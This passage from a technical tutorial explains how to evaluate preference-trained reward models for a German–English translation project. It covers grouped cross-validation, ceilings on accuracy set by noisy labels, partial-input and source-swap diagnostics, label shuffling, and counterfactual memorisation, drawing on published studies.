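1. Divide the 200 sentences into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Divide the other 160 sentences into four inner folds of 40. For each setting, train on three inner folds and validate on the fourth, until each has served once for validation.
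3. Choose the setting with the best average accuracy, train a model with it on all 160 sentences, and test that model on the outer fold.
4. Repeat for the other four outer folds and average the results.

The developer chooses the settings without using the test sentences, and bases the choice on 160 sentences instead of 20. But with ten settings, this takes 5 × (4 × 10 + 1) = 205 training runs, compared with 50 when each outer fold has a single validation set. The selected settings may also differ between outer folds, as *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* notes, so the final average describes the whole procedure, including the choice of settings. To get a model to use, the developer runs the selection once more on all 200 sentences.

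### The ceiling set by annotator disagreement

A low grouped accuracy can also come from unreliable labels. If a label matches the true order with probability q, and the model does so with probability a, independently of the label's errors, the measured accuracy is

aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

Even a perfect reward model's measured accuracy is only as high as the share of test labels that are correct. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which implies that about 84% of their labels are correct if every label is equally reliable. A measured accuracy of 70% would then correspond to a true accuracy of about 79%.

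The ceiling is lower if disagreement is concentrated in certain pairs. Suppose annotators always agree on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. They still agree 73% of the time, but no model can expect to score above 73%, because the labels on the remaining pairs are random. An agreement rate of 73% is therefore consistent with any ceiling from 73% to 84%.

Translation labels may be even less reliable. Ignoring ties, the Kendall's tau of 0.2 to 0.45 that Tan and Monz cite means that annotators order 60% to 72% of pairs the same way. At 60% agreement, the highest accuracy a reward model can reach is between 60% and 72%, so a model with 70% accuracy could have almost nothing left to learn from the labels.

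Noise in test labels lowers measured accuracy directly, while noise in training labels partly averages out. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the training labels in four chat datasets, and the reward models still reached 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. Flipping 30% of the test labels would lower a score of 70% to 58% without any change in the model. The datasets had at least 30,000 examples, so training noise should average out less in a project with 1,200 pairs.

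Training accuracy helps to distinguish noisy labels from overfitting. A model that scores 72% on its training pairs and 70% on new sentences has hardly overfitted, so its low score must come from noisy labels or from failing to learn the task. Even if the model scores 98% on its training pairs and 70% on new sentences, better labels might raise the test score. The developer can check by having more annotators label the test pairs. If each label is independently right 84% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 93% of the time, so a model that is always right would score 93% instead of 84%.

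## Tests that withhold or swap part of the input

Accuracy doesn't show which part of the input a reward model uses. A model could order 70% of the pairs from new sentences correctly without using the German at all. To check what the model uses, a developer can remove information from its input and measure its accuracy again. Two of the four tests below train a partial-input model, which is given only the source sentence or only the response.

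| Test | What the developer does | Sound result on new sentences | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only model | Trains without the translations | 50% | The data or the code gives the answer away |
| Response-only model | Trains without the source | Above 50%, but clearly below the full model | The source adds little to what the full model can do |
| Source swap | Gives the trained full model a wrong source | Accuracy falls towards that of the response-only model | The full model hardly uses the source |
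| Label shuffling | Shuffles each sentence's ranking before training | 50% on average | The test labels influenced training or the choice of model |

### A model that sees only the source

To train a source-only model, the developer keeps the preference pairs and the training recipe but deletes the translations from the input. The two inputs in each pair are then identical, so the model must give them the same score. The Bradley-Terry loss is therefore ln 2, about 0.69, on every pair, and accuracy is 50% if a tie counts as half a correct answer.

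Any other result points to a fault in the data or the code. A program that counts ties as wins would report 100%. The two copies of the source might also differ. For example, if one system's output file stores the German source with curly quotation marks, and that system usually wins, the model can use them to pick the winner.

Source-only models are more revealing when an evaluation compares translations of different sentences. In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) examined WMT's yearly ranking of translation metrics by their agreement with human ratings. They added three "sentinel" metrics that lacked the information needed to judge a translation properly. One received only the source, one only the translation, and one only the human reference translation.

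Each sentinel consisted of XLM-RoBERTa large, a multilingual language model, with a small network on top. Perrella and colleagues trained the sentinels to predict human ratings from WMT 2017 to 2022, then ranked them alongside the metrics submitted in 2023. The ranking used Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. They calculated it in three ways: over all translations at once (pooled), separately for each source segment and then averaged, and separately for each translation system and then averaged. These are some of the results for Chinese–English:

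| Metric | Pooled | By segment | By system |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.650 | 0.421 | 0.610 |
| Translation-only sentinel | 0.580 | 0.201 | 0.578 |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.540 | 0.000 | 0.561 |
| Reference-only sentinel | 0.506 | 0.000 | 0.525 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.449 | 0.434 | 0.378 |
| COMET | 0.396 | 0.364 | 0.345 |
| BLEU | 0.119 | 0.208 | 0.093 |

With pooling, the source-only sentinel ranked fourth, ahead of COMET, even though it had no access to the translations. Metrics share a place in this ranking if a significance test can't separate them. When the correlation was calculated by segment, the source-only sentinel fell to last place, tied with the reference-only sentinel and a metric that assigns scores at random. GEMBA-MQM, which is based on GPT-4, rose from seventh to joint first. Perrella and colleagues suggest that it had less opportunity to learn the sentinels' patterns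 because it was not tuned on human ratings. The source-only sentinel also did well with pooling in the other two language pairs, with correlations of 0.469 for English–German and 0.334 for Hebrew–English.

### Why pooling rewards guesses about difficulty

Suppose a metric lowers its score for every name in a translation. If sentences with many names are harder to translate, their translations will have lower human ratings on average, so the metric will agree with the ratings across sentences. But translations of the same sentence should all contain the same names, so the penalty lowers their scores equally and doesn't help rank them.

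The possible benefit depends on how much the ratings differ between sentences. The best a source-only metric can do is predict each sentence's average rating. Its pooled correlation is then

√(variance between sentences / total variance)

A pooled correlation of 0.540 therefore implies that differences between sentence averages accounted for at least 29% (0.540²) of the variance in the Chinese–English ratings. In the earlier example of the legal clause and the greeting, these differences accounted for 97% of the variance, so a source-only metric could reach a pooled correlation of 0.98.

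In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) found the same effect in English–German data from WMT 2024. The source-only sentinel gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so its correlation within segments was 0.000. But its pooled ("global") correlation was 0.262, which placed it 13th of 26 metrics.

They also proved that the Pearson correlation of two sets of scores equals the correlation of all their pairwise differences. Pooling therefore amounts to comparing every translation with every other, regardless of source. The translation project's 800 translations form 319,600 pairs, but only 1,200 of them (about 0.4%) share a source sentence. At WMT's scale, the share is closer to 0.1%.

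Calculating a separate correlation for each segment removes the problem but can be unstable, particularly with only four translations per sentence. DiIanni and Deutsch instead pool the differences between translations of the same segment and calculate one correlation from them. The source-only sentinel scores zero on this measure too. A developer who already has preference labels can use accuracy within source groups.

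Perrella and colleagues acknowledge that grouping by segment doesn't show whether a metric can distinguish good translations from bad ones regardless of the source. An agency would need a metric with that ability to find the worst translations in a whole document. Pooled comparisons can reflect this ability, but a high pooled correlation doesn't establish it, since a metric can also achieve one by predicting which sentences are hard to translate.

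### A model that sees only the response

A response-only model should do better than chance, because some bad translations are also bad English. A reader can reject "The train falls out today" without seeing the German, which decides three of the six pairs for the train sentence. A general sense of style could decide a fourth, between "is cancelled today" and "has been cancelled for today". Only the two comparisons between "cancelled" and "late" require the source. A response-only model that got four pairs right and guessed the other two would average 83% accuracy.

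High response-only accuracy therefore has to be compared with the full model's accuracy on the same pairs before it can be called a problem. If the two are about equal, either the pairs rarely require the source or the full model hasn't learned to use it. A developer can tell which by testing the full model on only the pairs in which both translations are fluent but one has the wrong meaning.

Both models need a grouped split. The lookup table that scored 75% on familiar sentences was a response-only model. A response-only model can also apply some sentence-specific cues, because a word in the translation, such as "train", often identifies the source sentence.

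The 13-point limit for comparing two models on 40 test sentences applies here too. Using cross-validation results for all 200 sentences would reduce it to roughly 6 points.

The translation-only sentinel shows how well a metric can do by judging fluency alone. Its correlation within segments was 0.201 for Chinese–English, less than half of XCOMET-Ensemble's 0.421, and 0.396 for English–German, compared with XCOMET-Ensemble's 0.538. In WMT 2023's overall segment-level ranking, which combines pooled correlation with pairwise accuracy within segments, the sentinel came tenth, just ahead of COMET.

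### Swapping the source

A source swap tests the full model after training, without changing its weights:

1. Choose test sentences that were not in the training data, and record how the model orders each pair.
2. Replace the German sentence with an unrelated one of similar length, using the same replacement for both translations in a pair.
3. Score the translations again. Record the new accuracy and the share of pairs whose order changed.
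4. Repeat with several replacements and average the results.
5. As a control, replace the source with a German paraphrase, which should leave nearly every order unchanged.

Both translations need the same replacement source sentence so that the offset cancels. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that the drop in a single translation's score includes the difference between the original and replacement sources' offsets. A model could therefore show a large drop simply because it gives the replacement sentence a low offset.

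A well-chosen replacement source can reverse the correct ranking. If the new source is "Der Zug hat heute Verspätung", the correct translation is "The train is late today", which should score higher than both translations that say "cancelled". A model that keeps its original order isn't using the German to decide those pairs.

*RMGAP* (2026) applies this idea to chat. It takes several responses in different styles and writes a prompt to suit each one. For example, a terse definition of armed robbery goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual explanation goes with a request for a talk to teenagers. Three reward models from the Skywork series averaged between 64.7% and 70.0% accuracy. If the test uses each pair of responses with both of their prompts, a model that ignores the prompt scores 50%, because it ranks the two responses the same way both times and is right only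 once. A score of 70% would then mean the model was right under both prompts for at least 40% of pairs.

Running the swap on training sentences as well can help distinguish kinds of memorisation. If the model has memorised the English responses, it may still score them correctly with a wrong source. If it has instead learned to apply a cue only when it sees a particular German sentence, swapping that sentence out should remove the effect. Much higher accuracy with wrong sources on training sentences than on new ones therefore suggests that the model has probably memorised responses.

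### What a wrong source does to translation metrics

Cettolo, Gaido and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics*, swapped sources on a large scale while studying how to score speech translations. They calculated COMET and MetricX-24 scores using the correct audio transcripts as sources, then shuffled the transcripts at random among the segments and recalculated the scores, keeping the translations and references the same. They also tested versions of both metrics that use no source. The figures below are correlations of each metric's altered scores with its original scores, not with human ratings.

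| Test set | Metric | Shuffled source | No source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuST-C (TED talks) | COMET | 0.984 | 0.988 |
| MuST-C (TED talks) | MetricX-24 | 0.585 | 0.941 |
| Europarl-ST (parliamentary speeches) | COMET | 0.982 | 0.986 |
| Europarl-ST (parliamentary speeches) | MetricX-24 | 0.508 | 0.915 |

COMET's scores barely changed when the source was wrong, which is good evidence that this version largely ignores the source when it has a reference. Cettolo and colleagues suspect that it learned to give the reference much more weight. A reference already conveys most of the source's meaning, so the result doesn't show that COMET would ignore the source if, like the project's reward model, it had no reference.

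MetricX-24 responds to the source, but the last column shows that its scores changed far less when it had no source than when it had a wrong one. A wrong source apparently acts as evidence that the translation is bad, so swapping the source can greatly exaggerate how much a metric depends on the right one.

The study also does not show whether a swap changes the ranking of translations. Cettolo and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for each translation system and language pair, so each source segment contributed only one translation to a correlation. A metric could have a correlation of 0.98 and still reverse many close comparisons between translations of the same sentence.

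### Prompt-independent reward in chat models

Chat reward models can also learn preferences that have nothing to do with the prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that Bradley-Terry training encourages this, because a model can widen the reward gap between two responses just by learning to tell them apart. Without using an extra model, they split the reward into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the response, and a prompt-related part. They then use the prompt-free gap between two responses to decide which training pairs to prioritise. In their toy examples, this gap reflected the reward model's bias towards features of the responses alone.

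*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the prompt can be recovered from a response. The researchers collected four responses to each of 20,000 prompts and trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from each response. Features shared by the four responses are likely to reflect the prompt, while differences such as length and flattery should average out. The reconstruction error, s, is lower when a response fits its prompt better.

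The decoder was tested on 300 preferred responses and on rewrites that GPT-4o-mini had made longer or more flattering. With several responses per prompt in its data, the decoder gave the original the lower error 87.7% of the time. With the same total number of responses but only one for each of 80,000 prompts, it did so 83.3% of the time. Multiple responses to one prompt help because the decoder has to separate what they share from what varies.

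The decoder chose correctly between the preferred and rejected responses only 48.7% of the time. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that their measure adds information that the preference labels lack. Another explanation is that both responses usually address the prompt. The same would probably happen with translations, since a mistranslation such as "The train is late today" is just as clearly about a train as the correct translation.

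They then added the error to the Bradley-Terry loss:

L = −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) + k(s_w − s_l))

Here s_w and s_l are the errors for the preferred and rejected responses, and k sets the strength of the extra term. If the preferred response fits the prompt better, the term is negative and training pushes the two scores further apart, whereas a worse fit makes training push them apart less.

Lu and colleagues trained reward models on 70,000 preference pairs with and without the extra term. With the term, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8% for a 9-billion-parameter model and from 72.5% to 74.5% for a 2-billion-parameter one. They report results for the best-performing value of k, so some of the gain may come from that choice. The larger model's accuracy at choosing a long answer that stayed on topic over one that drifted also rose, from 50.0% to 64.2%. Accuracy on safety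 questions fell by 1.5 points for the larger model and 4.2 for the smaller. The method penalises answers that look off-topic, which can include refusals of harmful requests.

A developer who checks only whether scores vary with the prompt can easily miss prompt-independent reward. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same fixed instruction and found that the scores still clustered by original prompt. Responses to one prompt resemble one another, so a model can give them similar scores without seeing the prompt. But the clusters no longer reflected quality. On HelpSteer, a set of rated chat responses, the correlation between the models' average scores and the average human ratings for each prompt fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15.

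### Shuffling labels within groups

Label shuffling leaves the input intact but removes the connection between quality and preference. The developer randomly reassigns the ranks among the four translations of each German sentence, derives the six preference pairs from the new ranking, and trains the model as usual. The developer also has to shuffle the validation labels, or early stopping could select a model whose predictions happen to match the real labels.

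A model trained on shuffled labels should score 50% on average against the real labels of new sentences. If it consistently does better, the test labels have leaked into the process, perhaps because the developer kept whichever checkpoint scored highest on the test set. One run isn't enough to show this, because with 40 test sentences even random scores give an accuracy with a standard error of 3.9 points. The model may also have learned a chance pattern from the shuffled labels, such as a preference for long translations, which would push its accuracy up or down on many test sentences at once. If the developer shuffles 19 times and the model trained on real labels beats all 19 results, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 20.

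The developer can also use the shuffled model to measure memorisation, by holding out one pair from each training sentence and labelling it according to the shuffled ranking. Almost any accuracy above 50% on these pairs comes from response recall or sentence-specific cues, so the result is easier to interpret than the split gap, which real knowledge of translation can shrink.

Shuffling absolute ratings within groups leaves each source sentence's average rating unchanged, so a model can still learn which sentences are hard and get a high pooled correlation. To remove that information, the developer has to shuffle the averages between sentences instead.

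Reward-model studies seem not to report within-group shuffling, but Modrzejewski and Radzikowski shuffled average ratings between prompts. They trained models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on HelpSteer ratings, with four responses per prompt. One version learned each prompt's correct average rating, a second learned another prompt's average, and a third learned only the differences between responses to the same prompt.

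They then used each model to select the best 30% of responses across 1,123 new prompts. For the larger model, training with each prompt's correct average quality raised the mean rating of the selected responses by 0.111 points over training with shuffled averages and by 0.118 over training with none, on a scale from 0 to 4. The averages did not help the model order responses to the same prompt, where the version trained without them did slightly better (76.1% compared with 75.3%).

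### Does the full model use the shortcut?

A successful partial-input model shows that the data contain a shortcut, but the full model may not use it. If shorter translations usually win, a response-only model might learn to score them higher because it has little other information, while a full model trained on the same pairs could learn to score translations by how well their meaning matches the German.

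Even if a partial-input model fails to predict the preferences, the data may still contain shortcuts. Neither a source-only nor a response-only model can learn a shortcut that requires both texts, such as favouring translations with about as many words as the source.

Perrella and colleagues looked for signs that full metrics use the same patterns as the sentinels. XCOMET-Ensemble's scores had a pooled correlation of 0.750 with the source-only sentinel's scores, but only 0.650 with the human ratings. If the two metrics were related only through the human ratings, their correlation would be about 0.35, the product of their correlations with those ratings (0.650 × 0.540). The much higher figure is suspicious, but Perrella and colleagues acknowledge that the metrics share a similar architecture and much of their training data. Both may also detect real differences in difficulty that noisy ratings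 capture poorly. The correlation can't show whether XCOMET-Ensemble would score translations differently without clues about difficulty.

The source swap answers the objection most directly of the four tests because it runs the full model on a changed input. Label shuffling trains a different model with the same architecture, so it shows what the training setup can memorise, not what the original model relies on.

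Swapping the source sentences is more informative when the model's ranking of a pair doesn't change. If the full model scores 70% with the right German sentences and 68% with wrong ones, and few pairs change order, it can't be relying much on the source. This doesn't prove that it uses a shortcut, because the unchanged rankings could reflect fluency. To find out, the developer has to change the translations, for example by lengthening the better one without altering its meaning.

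If accuracy instead falls to 52%, the source affects the model's decisions, but the test doesn't show how the model normally uses it. As with MetricX-24, the mismatch itself may have disturbed the scores. A model that scores both translations as completely wrong may order them almost at random, even if it usually ranks the shorter one higher.

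## Measuring memorisation by training with and without a group

A developer can measure how much a reward model memorises from the real labels by training it with and without the pairs from one source sentence, then comparing how well it orders those pairs. Label shuffling shows only how much the training set-up can memorise. Researchers call the difference between the two training runs counterfactual memorisation. Vitaly Feldman defined it for classifiers in his paper on the benefits of memorising rare cases, and Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues extended it to language models in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021).

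For a preference pair i from source group g, counterfactual memorisation is

CM(i) = E[p(i) | g in training] − E[p(i) | g not in training]

where p(i) is the Bradley-Terry probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's choice. E stands for the average over many training runs, which differ in the other sentences they include and in random details such as the order of the batches. Sentence offsets cancel within p(i), and general shortcuts affect both averages in much the same way. The difference therefore comes mainly from response recall and sentence-specific cues.

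### Estimating it from one set of runs

Leaving out one source group at a time is very slow because results vary randomly between training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, calculate that it takes on the order of 1/σ² runs for every item left out, where σ is the standard error the developer will accept. With 200 source groups and a standard error of 0.1, that is about 20,000 runs. They instead train each model on a random subset and use every run to estimate every item's memorisation value. This takes on the order of 1/σ² runs in total, or about 100.

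For the translation project, the steps are:

1. Fix the training recipe, including the number of epochs.
2. Choose 160 of the 200 source groups at random and train a reward model on them.
3. Score all 800 translations, including the ones in the training data, and record p(i) for all 1,200 pairs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, starting from the same pretrained model.
5. For each pair, average p(i) over the runs that included its group, and subtract the average over the runs that left it out.

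A developer who repeats grouped cross-validation has already trained the models needed to measure memorisation. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of people's preferences about how chat models use stored memories, had only 291 preference pairs. It repeated five-fold cross-validation ten times, keeping each participant's pairs together. Of the 50 resulting models, 40 were trained on any given pair and ten were not. The study needed only the held-out predictions, but scoring the training pairs too would have been enough to calculate counterfactual memorisation.

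The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a developer trains eight reward models, four with the group for "Der Zug fällt heute aus" and four without it. For the pair in which "cancelled today" beat "late today", the four models with the group give the annotator's choice probabilities of 0.95, 0.91, 0.97 and 0.93. The other four give 0.62, 0.48, 0.70 and 0.56. The averages are 0.94 and 0.59, so counterfactual memorisation is 0.35, with a standard error of about 0.05. The table adds three more pairs:

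| Pair, with the annotator's choice first | With the group | Without the group | CM |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cancelled today" / "late today" | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| "cancelled today" / "has been cancelled for today" | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| "cancelled today" / "falls out today" | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| A mislabelled pair from another sentence | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The last two values are almost equal, but for opposite reasons. The models reject "falls out today" whether or not they have trained on the sentence, whereas they fail to fit the mislabelled pair even after training on it. Real data show the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues found low memorisation for the hardest documents because even models trained on them predicted them badly. Dankers, Titov and Hupkes found in *Memorisation Cartography* (2023) that translation systems still did badly on the noisiest training examples after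 100 epochs. A developer should therefore report both averages as well as the difference.

A pair can also have high counterfactual memorisation without changing order. If p(i) rises from 0.70 to 0.98, counterfactual memorisation is 0.28, although a typical model ranks the pair correctly in both cases. To count only changes in order, the developer can replace p(i) with 1 if the pair is ordered correctly and 0 otherwise. The average of this measure over all pairs is training accuracy minus accuracy on new sentences. The extra runs are worthwhile because they give a value for each pair.

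A high memorisation value isn't a reason to delete a pair. Feldman and Zhang found that about 32% of the images in ImageNet, a large image-recognition dataset, had memorisation values of at least 0.3. Removing those images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. In translation, Dankers and colleagues found higher memorisation for examples with rare words and, to a lesser extent, for longer sentences. Leaving out the highly memorised examples generally harmed translation quality most, but systems trained on them were more likely to produce unrelated output when one of those sentences was slightly altered.

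### How many runs are enough

The effect of a single training example can be tiny compared with the variation between training runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) trained a small network on a dataset about concrete, leaving out one example at a time. Predictions varied so much between runs that the effect of leaving out an example showed up only in averages over a very large number of runs.

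Estimates from random subsets need fewer training runs. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 language models, each on a random quarter of the data, and checked whether separate sets of models ranked documents in the same order. The rankings varied a lot between small sets but agreed closely once each set had about 96 models. Dankers and colleagues trained 40 translation systems per language pair, each on a random half of a one-million-example dataset. The memorisation values from the first 20 systems correlated at 0.94 with those from the second 20. Feldman and Zhang used 2,000 to 4,000 runs, partly because they also estimated how each training image affected each test image.

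The method needs at least two models. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy in language models, shows that one pair of models gives an unbiased but noisy estimate when each example has an even chance of being in the training data. The translation project could divide its sentences into two halves of 100 and train one model on each half, so that every sentence is in the training data of exactly one model. The estimate for any one preference pair would be unreliable, but the average over all 200 sentences would be much steadier.

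A model trained on half the data, or 100 sentences, may memorise a different amount from one trained on all 200. Feldman and Zhang trained on 70% of the data to stay closer to the full dataset while still leaving each example out often enough to measure memorisation.

### Why the whole source group has to be left out

Leaving out one pair while its siblings stay in the training data underestimates memorisation. The lookup table that scores each translation by its share of wins shows by how much. Its accuracy is 100% when it is trained on all six pairs for a sentence and 50% without the sentence, so its true memorisation is 50 percentage points. The measured value depends on what the developer leaves out:

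| Left out of training | Accuracy on the pairs left out | Measured memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | 75% | 25 points |
| One translation and its three pairs | 67% | 33 points |
| The whole source group | 50% | 50 points |

With K translations per sentence, the table still scores 1 − 1/K on a single left-out pair, so the measured memorisation is only 1/K. For 18 translations, that would be less than 6 percentage points, even though the table relies entirely on memorisation. More translations per sentence make memorisation harder to detect this way, because the left-out preference can be inferred from the other pairs for the same sentence, and more of those remain in the training data.

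*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) notes that removing one member of a cluster may hardly change a model, while removing the whole cluster changes it a lot. Zhang and colleagues observed a related effect in about 2 million news articles, roughly 38,000 of which had at least one near-duplicate. Among those 38,000, articles with more near-duplicates tended to have lower measured memorisation (a correlation of −0.39). They explain that a model trained without an article would probably still have trained on its near-duplicates.

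The developer can also leave out a larger unit than a source group, such as a document or all of one annotator's work. The measured memorisation then includes anything the model learned only from that document or annotator, such as recurring terminology or personal taste. To measure what a reward model memorises about sentences, it is best to leave out a single source group, after merging groups whose source sentences are nearly identical.

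### What chat reward models memorise

Verhoeven and colleagues applied this method to chat reward models in July 2026, and say that to their knowledge nobody had studied memorisation in reward models specifically before. They used two datasets in which people wrote prompts and judged the responses:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment (English subset) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | about 1,400 | about 770 |
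| Prompts, counting each turn of a conversation | 27,200 | 45,800 |
| Preference pairs | 57,900 | 137,000 |
| Responses per prompt | 3.75 on average at first, then 2 | 4 |
| Source of the responses | 21 models | 1 model |
| Judgement | Score from 1 to 100 | Choice of the best response |

They trained 25 reward models on each dataset, leaving each user's data out of five of the models. The models started from Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with 1 billion parameters, and training adjusted only added weights, equal to about 2% of the total. Earlier work suggests that models trained this way memorise less than models trained by adjusting the whole network. Validation accuracy was highest after one epoch, but they trained for three to make memorisation easier to study. By the end of the third, accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment.

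The reward model did well on most pairs whether or not they were in its training data, and high counterfactual memorisation was rare. To find out which pairs had it, Verhoeven and colleagues described each pair by features such as length, tone and which model wrote each response. They then trained a small neural network to predict memorisation from these features, and split each prediction into contributions from each feature. The features explained 39% of the variation in memorisation on PRISM and about a third on Community Alignment.

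*Easy pairs.* Memorisation was higher when users strongly preferred one response. On PRISM, as the gap between the user's two scores grew, performance rose steadily on training pairs but changed little on pairs left out of training, except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a misuse of the model's capacity, because a good reward model would generalise to clear cases and memorise only the subtle ones.

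*Artefacts of data collection.* On PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which models had written the responses. The reward models learned to favour certain models' styles and memorised the cases where users chose otherwise. On Community Alignment, memorisation was especially high for users with no more than a secondary education. Nearly all of them joined in a second recruitment wave, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or their topics. They conclude that the reward models had picked up on the recruitment wave. But almost everyone in that wave had this level of education, so the data can't show whether the wave or education explains the memorisation.

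The reward models gave higher scores to longer, more complex responses and to responses that did what the user asked. They applied these patterns readily to new pairs, but they memorised exceptions in which a user had preferred a short answer or a refusal. On PRISM, a separate automated search for features linked the most memorised pairs to very brief winning responses, sometimes a single word.

Counterfactual memorisation mostly cancels out a general shortcut, but the last result suggests an indirect way to find one. If the shorter translation won in most of the translation project's most memorised pairs, the reward model has probably learned to prefer longer translations in general.

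As a check, Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model. For each user, eight runs included that user's data and two left it out. The larger model memorised slightly more, but its memorisation values correlated strongly with the smaller model's, and the same groups of features were important.

### Limits of the study

Leaving out users mostly leaves out their prompts too, because users usually wrote their own. In about 2% of cases in Community Alignment, users instead received a ready-made opening prompt that others also saw. Memorisation of those prompts is probably underestimated, because other users' choices stayed in the training data. For the other prompts, the method can't distinguish memorising a prompt from memorising a user's tastes. Verhoeven and colleagues reply that memorisation varied much more between pairs from the same user than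 between users.

The finding about easy pairs may partly reflect how the researchers trained and measured the models. For PRISM, they built the gap between the user's scores into the loss function. They cite the Llama 2 developers' observation that this helps with clearly different responses and hurts with similar ones. For Community Alignment, they did not give the models this gap directly but estimated it afterwards from pairs that several users had judged. When those users disagreed, the same pair had opposite labels. A model cannot fit both labels, so it would perform worse on these training pairs however much it memorised.

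Only five runs leave out each user, so the value for any single pair is imprecise. If p(i) has a standard deviation of 0.2 between runs, its average over five runs has a standard error of 0.09, and counterfactual memorisation has a standard error of 0.10. Broad patterns across tens of thousands of pairs can still be visible despite this noise.

Verhoeven and colleagues used a random split of pairs to test the network that predicted memorisation from features. PRISM has about 41 pairs per user, and details such as age, religion and location can come close to identifying an individual. The network could therefore learn how much the reward models had memorised about particular users and use this to predict memorisation of their other pairs. The features may explain less of the variation in memorisation for new users.

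Counterfactual memorisation measures a causal effect because it compares training with and without the same data. The links between memorisation and features such as length are only associations, as Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge. To show that length causes memorisation, they would have to change the length of responses and retrain the model.

The amounts of memorisation they measured don't transfer directly to a small translation project with 200 sentences. PRISM has 48 times as many pairs as the project, and Community Alignment has 114 times as many. The project has fewer examples that contradict a false cue, so its reward model could memorise more. But training for one epoch, instead of the study's three, would probably reduce memorisation.

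### Faster estimates that can mislead

Training a reward model once on all the data, then retraining only its small final scoring layer on each subset, would save time but could miss most of the memorisation. Feldman and Zhang tried this with an image classifier. Each run was 720 times faster, but they found only 38 images with memorisation above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The rest of the network had already trained on every image, so removing an image from the last step changed little. Freezing a pretrained model that has never trained on the preference data avoids this problem, but it measures memorisation only in the scoring layer.

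Dankers and colleagues predicted memorisation from features of the source sentence and its translation. They trained the predictor on English–German examples, and its predictions for the other four language pairs correlated at about 0.7 with the measured values. Adding information from a single training run improved the predictions. But the predictor was built for translation systems and needs measured values to learn from, so a developer would first have to carry out the full procedure on a reward model.

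### Training and validation curves

The gap between training accuracy and grouped validation accuracy estimates average memorisation from a single run. To see when the gap appears, the developer saves the model several times per epoch and scores the same training and validation pairs each time. If the pairs are shuffled, the gap may appear before the first epoch ends, because each translation occurs in several pairs.

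Published results differ widely on how reward models perform after the first epoch. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when a reward model was trained on the same data again. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), which trained on HH-RLHF, training and validation performance rose almost together during the first epoch. Training performance then kept improving, while test performance levelled off or fell slightly. But *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of length preferences in reward models, found no significant fall in accuracy even after five epochs.

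A flat validation curve doesn't rule out memorisation, because a reward model can memorise its training sentences without getting worse on new ones. When that happens, only the training curve changes. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, validation accuracy began to fall at around the fifth epoch, but memorisation kept growing with further training, up to 60 epochs.

Loss can rise without accuracy falling. If the model scores the worse translation in a pair 0.5 points above the better one, the loss on that pair is 0.97. If all its scores then triple, the loss rises to 1.70, but accuracy doesn't change. Rising validation loss with steady accuracy therefore means the model has become overconfident but still ranks translations as well as before.

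The curves also depend on timing, because a model may partly forget pairs from early batches by the end of an epoch. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) accounts for this by defining memorisation separately for each combination of when the model trained on an example and when the researcher tests the model on it. For a reward model, the training pairs used for the curves should come from the whole epoch, not just the latest batches.

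With 20 validation sentences, the standard error is about 6.6 points, larger than the 2- and 3-point falls that Verhoeven and colleagues saw. Comparing checkpoints on the same sentences reduces this noise, as does averaging curves across grouped cross-validation folds. Even a precise curve is weak evidence of how well the reward model will hold up when a developer optimises a policy against it. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), small differences in validation loss between reward models did not predict which ones would fail. The model with the highest loss withstood optimisation, while some with lower losses did not.

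### Adding sentences while keeping the number of pairs fixed

A learning curve plots accuracy on new data against the amount of training data. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons and found that each doubling raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 points. They varied the number of comparisons, so their curve can't show whether the gain came from new posts or from more comparisons per post.

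A developer can separate the two by varying the number of sentences while keeping the number of pairs fixed. After setting aside 40 sentences for testing, the translation project could train its reward model on 480 pairs in three ways: 80 sentences with six pairs each, 120 with four, or 160 with three. If accuracy on the test sentences rises with the number of training sentences, the reward model needs more varied sentences, and annotators should compare translations of new sentences instead of more translations of the old ones.

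This comparison also varies the number of translations, since 80 sentences have 320 translations and 160 sentences have up to 640. To hold that number fixed too, the developer can compare 160 sentences with one pair each against 80 sentences with two pairs each, where a sentence's two pairs have no translation in common. Both sets then contain 160 pairs and 320 translations. However, 160 pairs may be too few for the reward model to learn anything useful from either set.

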